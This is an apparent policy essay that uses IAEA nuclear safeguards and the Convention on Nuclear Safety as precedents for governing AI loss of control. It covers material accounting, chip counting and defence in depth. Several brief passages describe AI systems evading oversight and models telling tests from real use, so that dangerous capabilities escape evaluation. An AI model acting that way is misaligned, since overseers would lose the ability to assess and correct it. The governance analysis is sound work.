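# Nuclear safety conventions and nuclear safeguards as precedents for governing unintended harm from AI

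## Nuclear safety, nuclear safeguards and the question for AI

Governments manage the dangers of civil nuclear technology through two separate international regimes. Under safeguards, inspectors check that a state has not diverted nuclear material from declared peaceful use to make weapons. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents at nuclear facilities and limiting their effects. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that began work in 1957, has a very different role in each. It runs safeguards with its own inspectors and can report a state to the United Nations Security Council. On safety, it publishes standards that are advisory for most national activities, sends experts to plants when governments invite them, and supports treaties under which states review one another's performance.

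The difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because people who want international control of it often name the IAEA as their model. Some of the harms they fear are deliberate, such as a criminal group using an AI model to attack a hospital's computers. Others are unintended, such as loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Whether nuclear safety or nuclear safeguards is the relevant precedent depends on whether the harm is deliberate or unintended.

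### Accident and diversion

A power reactor splits uranium atoms in its fuel and turns the heat into electricity. The used fuel contains plutonium, which a state can separate chemically and build into a bomb. It also contains intensely radioactive waste products, which escape into the air and water if the fuel melts and the barriers around it fail. Very little escapes in ordinary operation, as Monica Washington notes in *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (1997), a legal study of how states check each other's reactors.

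Someone has to decide to divert nuclear material and then hide the diversion, and the plant may run perfectly throughout, whereas an accident requires no decision. On 28 March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and partly melted. David Fischer, a former IAEA official who helped negotiate the agency's founding treaty, attributes the accident to a faulty valve and a series of misunderstandings by the operators in his *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). Nobody was physically hurt and no significant radiation escaped the containment building, but the accident wrecked an expensive plant, damaged the whole industry's reputation and benefited nobody.

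A plant can therefore pass every safeguards check and still be dangerous. Fischer lists the defects of the WWER-440/230, an early Soviet reactor design: pressure vessels that turned brittle, limited means of cooling the core in an emergency, too few backup systems, deficient instruments and no containment for a severe accident. Reactors of this type at Bohunice in Slovakia and Kozloduy in Bulgaria alarmed neighbouring countries. A safeguards inspection would not reveal these defects, because it checks how much nuclear material the plant holds and whether that matches the state's declaration. Conversely, a safe, well-run reactor can supply a weapons programme.

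| | Safeguards | Nuclear safety |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Secret diversion of material to weapons | An accident that releases radiation |
| Actor | A state that means to deceive | An operator or regulator that makes mistakes, often with failing equipment |
| Object watched | Nuclear material and the records of it | Plant design, operation, staff and the national regulator |
| Method | Accounting for material, with inspection by the IAEA | National duties, advisory standards, peer review, notification and assistance |
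| Consequence for a state that falls short | A report to the Security Council, loss of assistance | Advice and criticism from other states, but no penalty |
| Consequence if the regime fails | One more state with material for a bomb | Contamination at home and possibly abroad |

In the safety column, peer review means assessment by other states, regulators or operators, who can advise but not punish. Sabotage falls partly in both columns, because a saboteur intends harm but need not steal any material. States cover it with further rules on the physical protection of plants and fuel.

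### How the two came apart

The first serious plan for international control of nuclear energy had little need to distinguish safety from safeguards. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 working paper for American policy-makers, proposed a supranational authority that would own and manage all "dangerous atomic activities" and leave the rest to national and private bodies. The report used "dangerous" chiefly to mean useful for weapons, but the authority would also have been responsible for accidents at its plants, as their only operator.

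Bernard Baruch, the US representative to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, turned the idea into a formal proposal that June. The Soviet Union rejected it and proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, which the United States rejected. Scholars still disagree about why the plan failed. Washington cites the view that Moscow objected only to this particular form of control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), political scientist Sophia Hatz's review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, reports two other explanations. One is that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The other is that sovereignty concerns, secrecy and domestic politics had already weakened support. These explanations are compatible, and under any of them the great powers would not have handed over their reactors.

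President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1953. 81 nations approved its Statute in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. Article III allows the agency to set safety standards, but they bind only its own operations and those that use materials, equipment, services or information supplied by it or at its request. The standards apply to a state's other activities only if the state asks. The same article limited safeguards in much the same way, so the agency began with roughly equal authority over safety and safeguards.

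Article XII also provides for a single staff of inspectors for both safety and safeguards, with access "at all times to all places and data" necessary for their work. They were to check whether a state was keeping its promise not to use the agency's help for military purposes and whether it was observing the agency's health and safety measures. They would report any breach of either to the Director General, who would pass it to the Board of Governors, the agency's executive body of member states. The Board had to report non-compliance to the Security Council, so on paper a breach of a radiation limit could reach the Council through the same process as missing plutonium.

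The drafters expected this to apply widely. According to Fischer, they tacitly assumed that the IAEA would supply many national projects with fuel and equipment, and that mandatory safety standards would spread with the supplies. By 1958 the political climate had made some of the agency's main tasks unworkable, and in practice the agency required states to apply its safety measures only in its own projects and in technical assistance. Serious accidents occurred at Windscale in Britain and Kyshtym in the Soviet Union in the agency's first months, but both sites served weapons programmes, so the new safety powers did not apply to either.

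In *The Relevance and Method of Application of Agency Safeguards* (1959), the IAEA already treated the control of military use and the setting of health standards as distinct tasks. According to Fischer, decisions by its Board in 1959 and 1960 ensured that safeguards inspection would stay separate from the application of safety measures.

*The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (1960), which the Board approved on 31 March 1960, set separate rules for safety inspection. These rules are the nearest the world has come to a global safety inspectorate for reactors, but they covered only operations that the agency assisted. The agency could inspect such an operation up to twice a year if it involved more than a set quantity of radioactive material or could expose a person to more than 3 rems (an older unit of radiation dose) in 13 weeks. Below those thresholds, the agency had no right of routine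 inspection. It could make extra inspections if the state reported a major incident or if the Board specifically ordered them. The state had to notify the agency within 48 hours of detecting a major incident and send a yearly report on overexposed people and radioactive waste. The state remained responsible for safety, and the agency accepted no liability.

Little came of this. Fischer records that the agency never formally appointed any safety inspectors, although staff from its health and safety division apparently carried out a few inspections in the early 1960s. In February 1976 the Board gave up the power altogether, replacing routine inspections with advisory "safety missions" that needed the state's agreement. The IAEA issued the revised rules that April. The standards remained obligatory for assisted operations, but the new rules included no way to verify compliance. They also allowed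 missions on the agency's own initiative, but Washington found that none had taken place by 1997, and that no uninvited inspection had taken place under the 1960 rules either.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which states approved in 1968, required its members without nuclear weapons to accept verification under IAEA safeguards, whether or not the agency had supplied them with anything. Nuclear safety had no comparable treaty until 1994, after the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had spread fallout across Europe.

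In Fischer's account, governments let inspectors in to look for bombs but kept them out when the subject was accidents partly because of complacency, since the civil industry had an excellent record until Three Mile Island. Commerce also played a part. When the agency began a large programme of reactor safety standards in 1974, some Western European experts resisted, and some suspected that it was a covert attempt to impose American standards on the growing French and German industries. The Board made the standards recommendations rather than requirements. Governments were also protecting their sovereignty. Even after Three Mile Island, the governors from France, West Germany, Canada and Britain repeated that national authorities bear the ultimate responsibility for safety. Fischer observes that countries with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance when all was well and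 gave it more to do when things went badly. He was an insider writing an anniversary history, but this observation is unflattering to the agency's members, and the dates support it.

States that already had the legal means to compel safety inspections chose not to use them. Because hardly anyone tried compulsory inspection, this history is not evidence that it fails. An agency that inspected AI companies for safety without an invitation, citing the IAEA as a precedent, would be claiming a power that the IAEA held but gave up.

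### What loss of control means

More than 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of general-purpose AI that the governments at the first AI Safety Summit initiated. The report divides the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. It classes loss of control as a malfunction and defines it as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

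Loss of control differs fairly clearly from malicious use, or misuse. When a criminal gang has an AI model write malware, the system does what its user wants, and the danger comes from the user. In a loss of control, neither the developer nor the user wants what the system is doing. One can follow the other. For example, a thief might steal a model, set it running and then find that he cannot stop it.

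Ordinary malfunction is harder to separate from loss of control. The same report lists, under reliability, systems that fabricate information, produce flawed code or give misleading advice. Such failures can do serious damage, but somebody who notices can correct the output or switch the system off. Loss of control begins when people can no longer do this. In its summary of the report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the legal blog Inside Privacy names some of the abilities a system would need to escape control, among them evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. Some failures fall between the two categories. AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, make it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm, so a fault that starts as a bug could end as something worse, much as the Three Mile Island accident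 started with a faulty valve.

Definitions of loss of control differ on who must have lost it. In a *Q&A* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describes models that diverge from their authorised constraints until a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the bad outcomes. If a company could not stop its own agent but the data centre hosting it could cut the power, the incident would seem to meet IST's definition but not the international report's, which requires the system to be beyond everyone's control. The choice of definition matters for any duty to notify, because IST's lower bar would cover many more incidents, and at an earlier stage.

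How likely any of this is remains disputed. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. It also noted that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected in evaluations. A more sceptical paper from October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, finds only "weak plausibility" for the scenarios. It still concludes that this finding justifies continued monitoring, particularly as models become more autonomous, and a regime of reporting and review needs little more justification than that to begin.

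### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, named the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Hundreds of AI and policy experts signed a statement that treated controlling AI as being as important as preventing nuclear war. *Can a dual mandate be a model* (Law and Ho, 2023) discussed what AI governance might learn from an agency that both promotes and controls a technology.

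The proposals that followed draw heavily on the agency's safeguards role. Several of the international frameworks in Hatz's review borrow the logic of non-proliferation, with advanced computer chips in place of uranium and plutonium and a group of leading states restricting who may have them. The review covers safety regulation separately, as a domestic matter. Only a minority of the work draws on nuclear safety. One example Hatz describes is Jeffrey Ding's study of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, where sharing the more complex technologies required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

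The safeguards approach makes sense for some purposes. If the fear is that a hostile group will acquire a dangerous AI model, controlling the inputs is an obvious place to start. Such controls might also help a little with accidents by limiting how many parties could have one, but they would not detect one. An inspector's count of a developer's chips could be correct on the day the developer lost control of its system, just as the fuel count could be correct at a reactor with a brittle vessel.

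Röhrlich warns against expecting too much from simple analogies. She records the objection, which applies to both nuclear regimes, that states largely controlled risky nuclear technology in the 1950s, while industry drives much of AI development. She also points out that states adopted the nuclear controls they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones available. The short life of the safety inspectorate is a good example of this.

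The nuclear safety regime that states accepted rests on each government's duties for its own plants, peer review, prompt notice of accidents and help for countries that suffer them. It has little power to compel, and it relies on operators also wanting to avoid accidents. A company that trains AI models presumably does not want to lose control of them. The question is how well a similar regime would suit the risk that it loses control anyway.

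## How safeguards detect deliberate diversion

Safeguards inspectors must allow for the possibility that the state they inspect is lying. The objective of safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as quoted in an article in the IAEA's Bulletin, is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material. The agency also hopes that the risk of early detection will deter states from diverting any.

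Under these agreements, diversion includes removing material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown", according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). A state is therefore in trouble if it cannot explain where its plutonium went, even if inspectors have not found a bomb or proved that anyone plans to build one.

### Declarations, accounts and inspections

A state must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. It also fills in a questionnaire on the plant's layout, the material the plant will handle and how the operator will keep its accounts. The IAEA uses the answers to divide the plant into material balance areas, which are zones where the operator can measure the material that enters, leaves or stays.

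The operator keeps a ledger of the plutonium and enriched uranium in each area, in grams. The operator updates the ledger when material arrives, leaves or changes through nuclear reactions, and takes a physical inventory from time to time. The state reports the results to the IAEA, whose staff match one plant's shipments against another's receipts, including shipments between countries.

Inspectors then compare the accounts with the plant itself. They examine the operator's records, count and weigh items, measure the material's radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They attach seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, and install cameras to watch an area between visits. At a reactor that runs for 18 months between refuellings, for example, inspectors can leave the core under seal and verify the fuel when the operator next opens it.

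Safeguards methods overlap because a state could hide diversion in several ways. An operator could falsify records, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant during an inspection. A dummy might pass a simple count, but its radiation would differ from that of real fuel. Borrowed material is harder to detect, unless inspectors visit both plants at the same time or have already sealed the material in place.

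### Significant quantities and missing plutonium

The IAEA plans much of this work around the significant quantity, which is roughly the smallest amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the uranium is that isotope.

How quickly inspectors need to notice a loss depends on how long a state would take to turn the material into bomb components. The table lists the IAEA's estimates of that time and the detection goals given in Edwin Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). Lyman was then a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry.

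| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

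The thresholds may be too high. A report from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), an American think tank, reproduces an estimate that a 20-kiloton bomb needs only 3 to 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, depending on the builder's skill. The IAEA's figure allows for material lost in manufacture, which may explain some of the difference.

At the end of each accounting period, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

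MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the stock that the operator physically measures at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 200 kg. It should have 600 kg. If the operator measures 595 kg, 5 kg is unaccounted for.

Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero when the material consists of separate items, such as the fuel assemblies at a power reactor, and any other result needs an explanation. The IAEA expects some discrepancy at plants that handle powders or liquids, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the equipment.

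The discrepancy can be large at reprocessing plants, which dissolve used fuel and separate out the plutonium. When a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year closes its accounts, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1%, which is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. This is one standard deviation, so errors of that size are routine. If somebody took 8 kg over the year, the shortfall would look like ordinary measurement error.

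A loss would have to be far larger than 80 kg to be detected reliably. Lyman gives a formula that the IAEA once used, based on a 95% chance of detecting a loss and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The formula puts the smallest loss that accounting can be expected to detect at 3.29 times the uncertainty, or about 263 kg (33 significant quantities) in this example. Taking stock monthly instead of yearly would reduce this to about 22 kg, which is still nearly three significant quantities.

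The example resembles Rokkasho, a large Japanese reprocessing plant for which the researcher Marvin Miller estimated a figure of 246 kg in 1990. Rokkasho is still unfinished after repeated postponements, according to *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a Japan Times article reposted by nuclear-news.

Smaller plants have had the same trouble in practice. By 1994 a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, after powder had built up inside its equipment. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open and measure the residue. The operator resisted until an American campaign group publicized the discrepancy, and it then spent more than two years and $100 million reducing the figure to below 10 kg. The shortfall did not prove theft, but for years the accounts could not rule it out, although the goal was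 to detect diversion within a month. At plants like these, the IAEA depends heavily on seals and cameras because the accounts alone are too imprecise.

### Undeclared sites and the Additional Protocol

Accounts also cover only what a state has declared. Iraq had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and ran a secret weapons programme anyway, much of it at undeclared sites that inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Until then, inspectors had mainly checked whether declarations were correct and had done much less to check whether they were complete.

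The IAEA began working to close this gap in 1993 and adopted the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. Each state chooses whether to add such a protocol to its safeguards agreement. A state that does must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and certain wastes, and give inspectors access to places that routine inspections don't cover.

If a state has a protocol in force, the IAEA may eventually conclude that all the state's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. Otherwise, the agency draws that conclusion only about the material the state has declared. According to figures from the early 2020s on the website Hiroshima for Peace, the agency had reached the stronger conclusion for 72 countries and was still evaluating another 60, while a further 45 had no protocol in force. Even the stronger conclusion is not certain. Lyman notes that the IAEA's head of safeguards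 conceded that the protocol would not ensure the discovery of every undeclared activity.

### Iran and the limits of enforcement

When inspectors can no longer trust a state's accounts, the Board of Governors, whose members are governments, decides whether the state's conduct counts as non-compliance and when to tell the Security Council. The Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, points out that the agency's Statute does not define non-compliance.

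On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. Murphy (2026) reported that November, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, that Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the strikes.

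The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60%, dated 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kg, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60% enrichment, that stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to verify the stock for 17 months.

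Diplomacy has not restored inspectors' access. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In June, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under an interim US-Iran deal (ABC News, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites*, 2026). In November, he told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

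By then the Board had already used its strongest formal power, voting in September to report Iran to the Security Council (The Express Tribune, 2026). The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Board had last referred Iran 20 years earlier. A report in Al-Monitor (2026) described the move as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions.

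Iran blames the attacks for disrupting inspections. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from PressTV, Iran's state broadcaster. He has a point that the attacks interrupted the inspections. But the United States, Britain, France and Germany say that no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors out, and the Board found Iran in non-compliance before the bombing.

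As long as inspectors had access, they could measure Iran's declared stock and report where Iran's conduct fell short. Any further action depended on Iran's consent and on agreement among the major powers, neither of which the agency had.

The limits on safeguards in the major powers would be a bigger problem for AI. The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept safeguards only at selected facilities under voluntary agreements, as Nuclear Engineering International notes in its account of the 2024 inspections. Two of the five, the United States and China, are home to the leading frontier AI developers, and both have a veto in the Security Council. An agency with the IAEA's powers would therefore have the least authority in the countries where its inspections were needed most.

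### Counting chips instead of plutonium

Many critics of an IAEA for AI object that AI has no equivalent of plutonium for inspectors to count. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that nuclear weapons require special materials that inspectors can detect even in tiny traces, while AI is essentially software used throughout society. They conclude that verification like the IAEA's would not work for AI.

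AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds the economic argument that the nuclear regime works rather like an export cartel, which needs to control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. In AI, the closest candidate is advanced chips. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them to China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up in time, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have.

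The objection is strongest when applied to the models themselves. The material balance equation works because removing plutonium from a store reduces the amount left. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing, however precise the measurements were.

The best reply to the critics is to count hardware instead. Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that chips are easier to monitor than nuclear supplies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Brundage imagines an agency that would know where the largest data centres are. Its inspectors would check that no chips had gone missing and that nobody had carried off a model on a portable drive.

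Chips are easier to account for than dissolved plutonium because, like fuel assemblies, they are separate items, so the accounts should balance exactly. If an inspector finds 9,990 chips where the records list 10,000, ten are missing. A reprocessing plant could lose far more than 0.1% of its plutonium without anyone being sure that any was missing. However, the count would cover only registered chips. Chips that companies bought before the scheme began, or that smugglers have moved since, would pose the same problem as Iraq's undeclared sites.

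Brundage thinks it may be quite feasible to keep track of the ten largest data centres, since each costs billions of dollars, but much harder to track the top 100, let alone the top 1,000. The AI equivalent of a significant quantity would also keep shrinking, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, which would bring in more of the smaller sites that are hardest to find.

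Timing could be a bigger difficulty. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, to give other governments time to react. Brundage suggests that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours, minutes or seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows. If he is right about even a few of them, monthly inspections would catch those changes too late.

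*Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) raises a political objection. States built up nuclear safeguards because they agreed that the threat was real, and Stewart saw no comparable agreement on how AI could cause a catastrophe. Brundage is more hopeful, at least about unintended harm, because hardly anyone wants AI to go rogue. That shared interest could support common minimum rules, but, as Brundage says of Iran, it does not settle what to do about a country that refuses to follow them.

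The critics are right that inspectors cannot keep accounts of models as they do of plutonium, but that does not rule out all verification in AI. Counting the chips in the largest data centres looks feasible for now, provided that the governments concerned let inspectors in.

### What a declared training run proves

Accounts can occasionally reveal an accident. In 2005 a pipe at the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in England, turned out to have leaked 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. Several safety indicators had malfunctioned, and Lyman reports that the first warning came from the department that kept the plutonium accounts. Chip accounts might likewise expose an AI system that was using computers nobody had assigned to it. But the leak at Thorp had gone on for about eight months before the accountants noticed it.

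Suppose that verification worked perfectly and without delay. A company declares that it will train a model on 100,000 chips for three months, and inspectors confirm that the chips are all there and that the company used them as it said. The inspectors could then be confident that the company did not use those chips to train a second model in secret, but they would not know whether the declared model will try to evade oversight, or whether the company could stop it if it did.

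Brundage would have the agency go further and audit models against safety standards. He also expects it to be very difficult to tell whether a company had switched off an important safety feature because the feature was slowing down research. Proof that the company had declared its training run would not show whether it met those standards, so auditors would need to test the model, examine the company's safeguards and judge whether its staff could shut the system down.

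## What the safety regime requires of states and operators

Reactor regulators already do for power plants what those auditors would have to do for AI. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires governments to ensure that someone does this work. Diplomats adopted the treaty in Vienna in June 1994, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and it took effect in October 1996. The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) lists 95 contracting parties, the states and regional bodies bound by the treaty, as of April 2024.

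### An incentive convention for power plants

The treaty, which its preamble calls an "incentive Convention", commits the parties to general principles of safety and leaves detailed standards to each country. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, points out that the treaty has no provisions for verification. If two parties disagree about what an article means, the treaty requires them only to consult each other at a meeting. The drafters relied on the parties' shared interest in avoiding accidents, and on their reluctance to defend a plant with poor safety to the other governments that review each national report.

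Loose terms made the treaty easier to join, since a government with poor reactors could sign first and improve them afterwards. Strict entry requirements would probably have kept out the countries whose reactors most worried their neighbours. But with such loose terms, membership is very little evidence that any particular plant is safe.

The convention applies only to land-based civil nuclear power plants and the on-site fuel stores and waste facilities that serve them. It leaves out research reactors, submarine reactors and reprocessing plants such as Thorp. It also appears to leave out the Akademik Lomonosov, a Russian floating power station whose two reactors the IAEA lists in its database. If the convention had existed in 1957, it would not have covered the accidents at Windscale or Kyshtym.

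These limits largely reflect what governments could agree on at the time. They already had a set of principles for power plants, which the IAEA had published in 1993, and the treaty's duties rest mainly on those. Experts were still working on equivalent principles for radioactive waste, so the preamble called for a separate treaty once they had finished. It mentioned only further technical work for the rest of the fuel cycle. Military reactors also raised the problem of secrecy. India declared on signing that the convention should cover military plants too, but the text did not change. Although the treaty was written largely because of Chernobyl, Ukraine entered a reservation for the shelter over the destroyed reactor there, so the treaty did not apply to it.

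### Duties of governments, regulators and operators

Most of the technical articles require each contracting party to take "the appropriate steps" to ensure a particular result. The legal duty falls on the government, which has to pass it on to a regulator and an operator through national law.

Article 6 covers plants that were already running when a country joined. The government must have their safety reviewed as soon as possible and ensure that the operator urgently makes all "reasonably practicable improvements". If a plant cannot reach the necessary level, plans "should" be implemented to shut it down as soon as practically possible, which is weaker than the "shall" used for reviews and improvements. The timing of the shutdown may take account of the country's energy supply and the social and economic effects.

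Article 6 leaves plenty of room for a government that wants to keep an unsafe plant open. The old Soviet reactors at Bohunice and Kozloduy, which had alarmed neighbouring countries, closed between 2002 and 2008 mainly because the European Union had made closure a condition of membership for Slovakia and Bulgaria. That was a much stronger inducement than anything in Article 6.

Article 7 is firmer and requires every party to have national safety rules, a licensing system and a ban on operating a plant without a licence. Each party must also inspect plants for compliance and enforce the rules, with powers that include suspending or revoking a licence. An operator therefore needs the regulator's approval before starting a reactor and can lose that approval later.

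Article 8 requires governments to give the regulator enough authority, expertise, money and staff for its job, and to keep it effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. Japan's safety agency still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power when three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. Japan had been a party to the convention for years, but nobody had the power to make it comply.

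Article 9 gives the licence holder prime responsibility for safety and requires the government to ensure that the licence holder meets it. *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), a report by an expert group that advises the IAEA's Director General, explains why. The operator controls the plant day to day, and a regulator that tried to take over the operator's prime responsibility could make the plant less safe. The regulator's job is to set rules, check the operator's work and stop the plant if necessary.

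Other articles require operators to have adequate funds and trained staff throughout the plant's life, and designers to allow for human error. Under Article 17, a government planning a new plant must consult neighbouring parties that an accident could affect and, on request, give them enough information to make their own assessment.

Article 14 requires a systematic safety assessment before construction, another before the plant enters service, and more throughout its life. The operator updates these assessments in light of experience and new information, and the regulator reviews them. Tests and inspections must also confirm that the physical plant still matches its design, because a pipe can corrode even in a reactor whose written safety case is excellent.

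### Defence in depth and proven technology

Under Article 18, a plant's design must provide "several reliable levels and methods of protection", an approach that engineers call defence in depth. The aim is for independent layers to back each other up, so that one failure does not cause a release. The 1999 report describes five levels:

1. Conservative design and good construction prevent faults.
2. Control systems and monitoring catch a fault before it develops.
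3. Emergency systems, such as backup cooling, control the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. Further equipment and procedures limit the damage if an accident goes beyond those plans.
5. Emergency services outside the plant protect people from any radiation that escapes.

These levels include physical barriers. In a typical Western plant, the radioactive material is held in ceramic pellets, which are sealed in metal tubes inside a steel vessel with walls up to 30 cm thick. A concrete containment building with walls at least a metre thick surrounds the vessel, according to *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body.

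The levels multiply protection only if they fail independently. The expert group therefore singled out fires, floods and earthquakes, which could disable several levels at once. It also warned that having other levels in place never justifies running a plant with one missing.

Article 18 also requires that the technologies in a plant be "proven by experience or qualified by testing or analysis". Allowing qualification by testing or analysis leaves room for new designs, but the expert group expected engineers to base a new type of plant as far as possible on earlier plants, research programmes and prototypes of an adequate size, and to introduce improvements cautiously.

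### The IAEA safety standards

The IAEA safety standards contain much of the detail that the convention leaves out. The IAEA's *Safety Standards and Security Guidelines* describes their three tiers. The Safety Fundamentals, at the top, set out one objective and ten principles. The Safety Requirements turn these into "shall" statements, which a country or plant must meet. The Safety Guides use "should" statements to recommend ways of meeting the requirements, and they allow equally effective alternatives.

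Despite the word "shall", none of this binds a government in its own nuclear programme. According to the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles*, the principles bind only the agency itself and the operations it assists, as under the 1956 Statute.

The IAEA's advisory standards can still shape binding rules. Britain's nuclear regulator measured its own assessment principles against them, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*. European regulators drew on them for a shared set of reference levels, and the convention grew out of the agency's 1993 principles. Most of the detailed rules that bind an operator are national law, and the international text gives its drafters a common starting point.

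### One accident in 10,000 reactor-years

The 1999 report gives figures for acceptable risk, which the convention does not. For existing plants, the target was less than one case of severe core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt, per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). For future plants, the target was one per 100,000. According to the report, emergency measures could make large releases of radiation at least ten times rarer than core damage.

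One in 10,000 sounds remote, but there are many reactors. In January 2026 the IAEA counted 415 in operation and 23 suspended, or about 440 in all. If every one of them exactly met the target, the expected number of accidents each year would be:

440 × 1/10,000 = 0.044

That is one accident roughly every 23 years. At the target for future plants, it would be one every 227 years.

Whether the industry has met the target depends on what counts as an accident. The table compares several counts and shows how often a fleet of 440 reactors would have an accident at the rate each count implies. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counted commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted by the end of 2012. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* used a longer list that includes research reactors.

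| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Reactor-years per accident | Interval for 440 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target for existing plants | | | 10,000 | 23 years |
| World Nuclear Association, "significant" accidents | 3 | 20,000 | 6,700 | 15 years |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 2,541 | 6 years |
| Raju, with each Fukushima reactor separate | 8 | 15,247 | 1,906 | 4 years |
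| Visualizing Energy, including research reactors | 10 | 19,000 | 1,900 | 4 years |

A standard formula for rare events shows how much the choice matters. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of exactly *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years is:

P(n) = (λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) / n!

At the target rate, 15,247 reactor-years should have produced about 1.5 accidents, and the chance of six or more is about 0.5%. Raju counts six, which would mean the historical fleet almost certainly did worse than the target. The trade body counts three, where the expected number is 2. The chance of three or more is then about one in three, so that record is compatible with the target. But the trade body also describes a partial core melt at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989 that it leaves out of its count.

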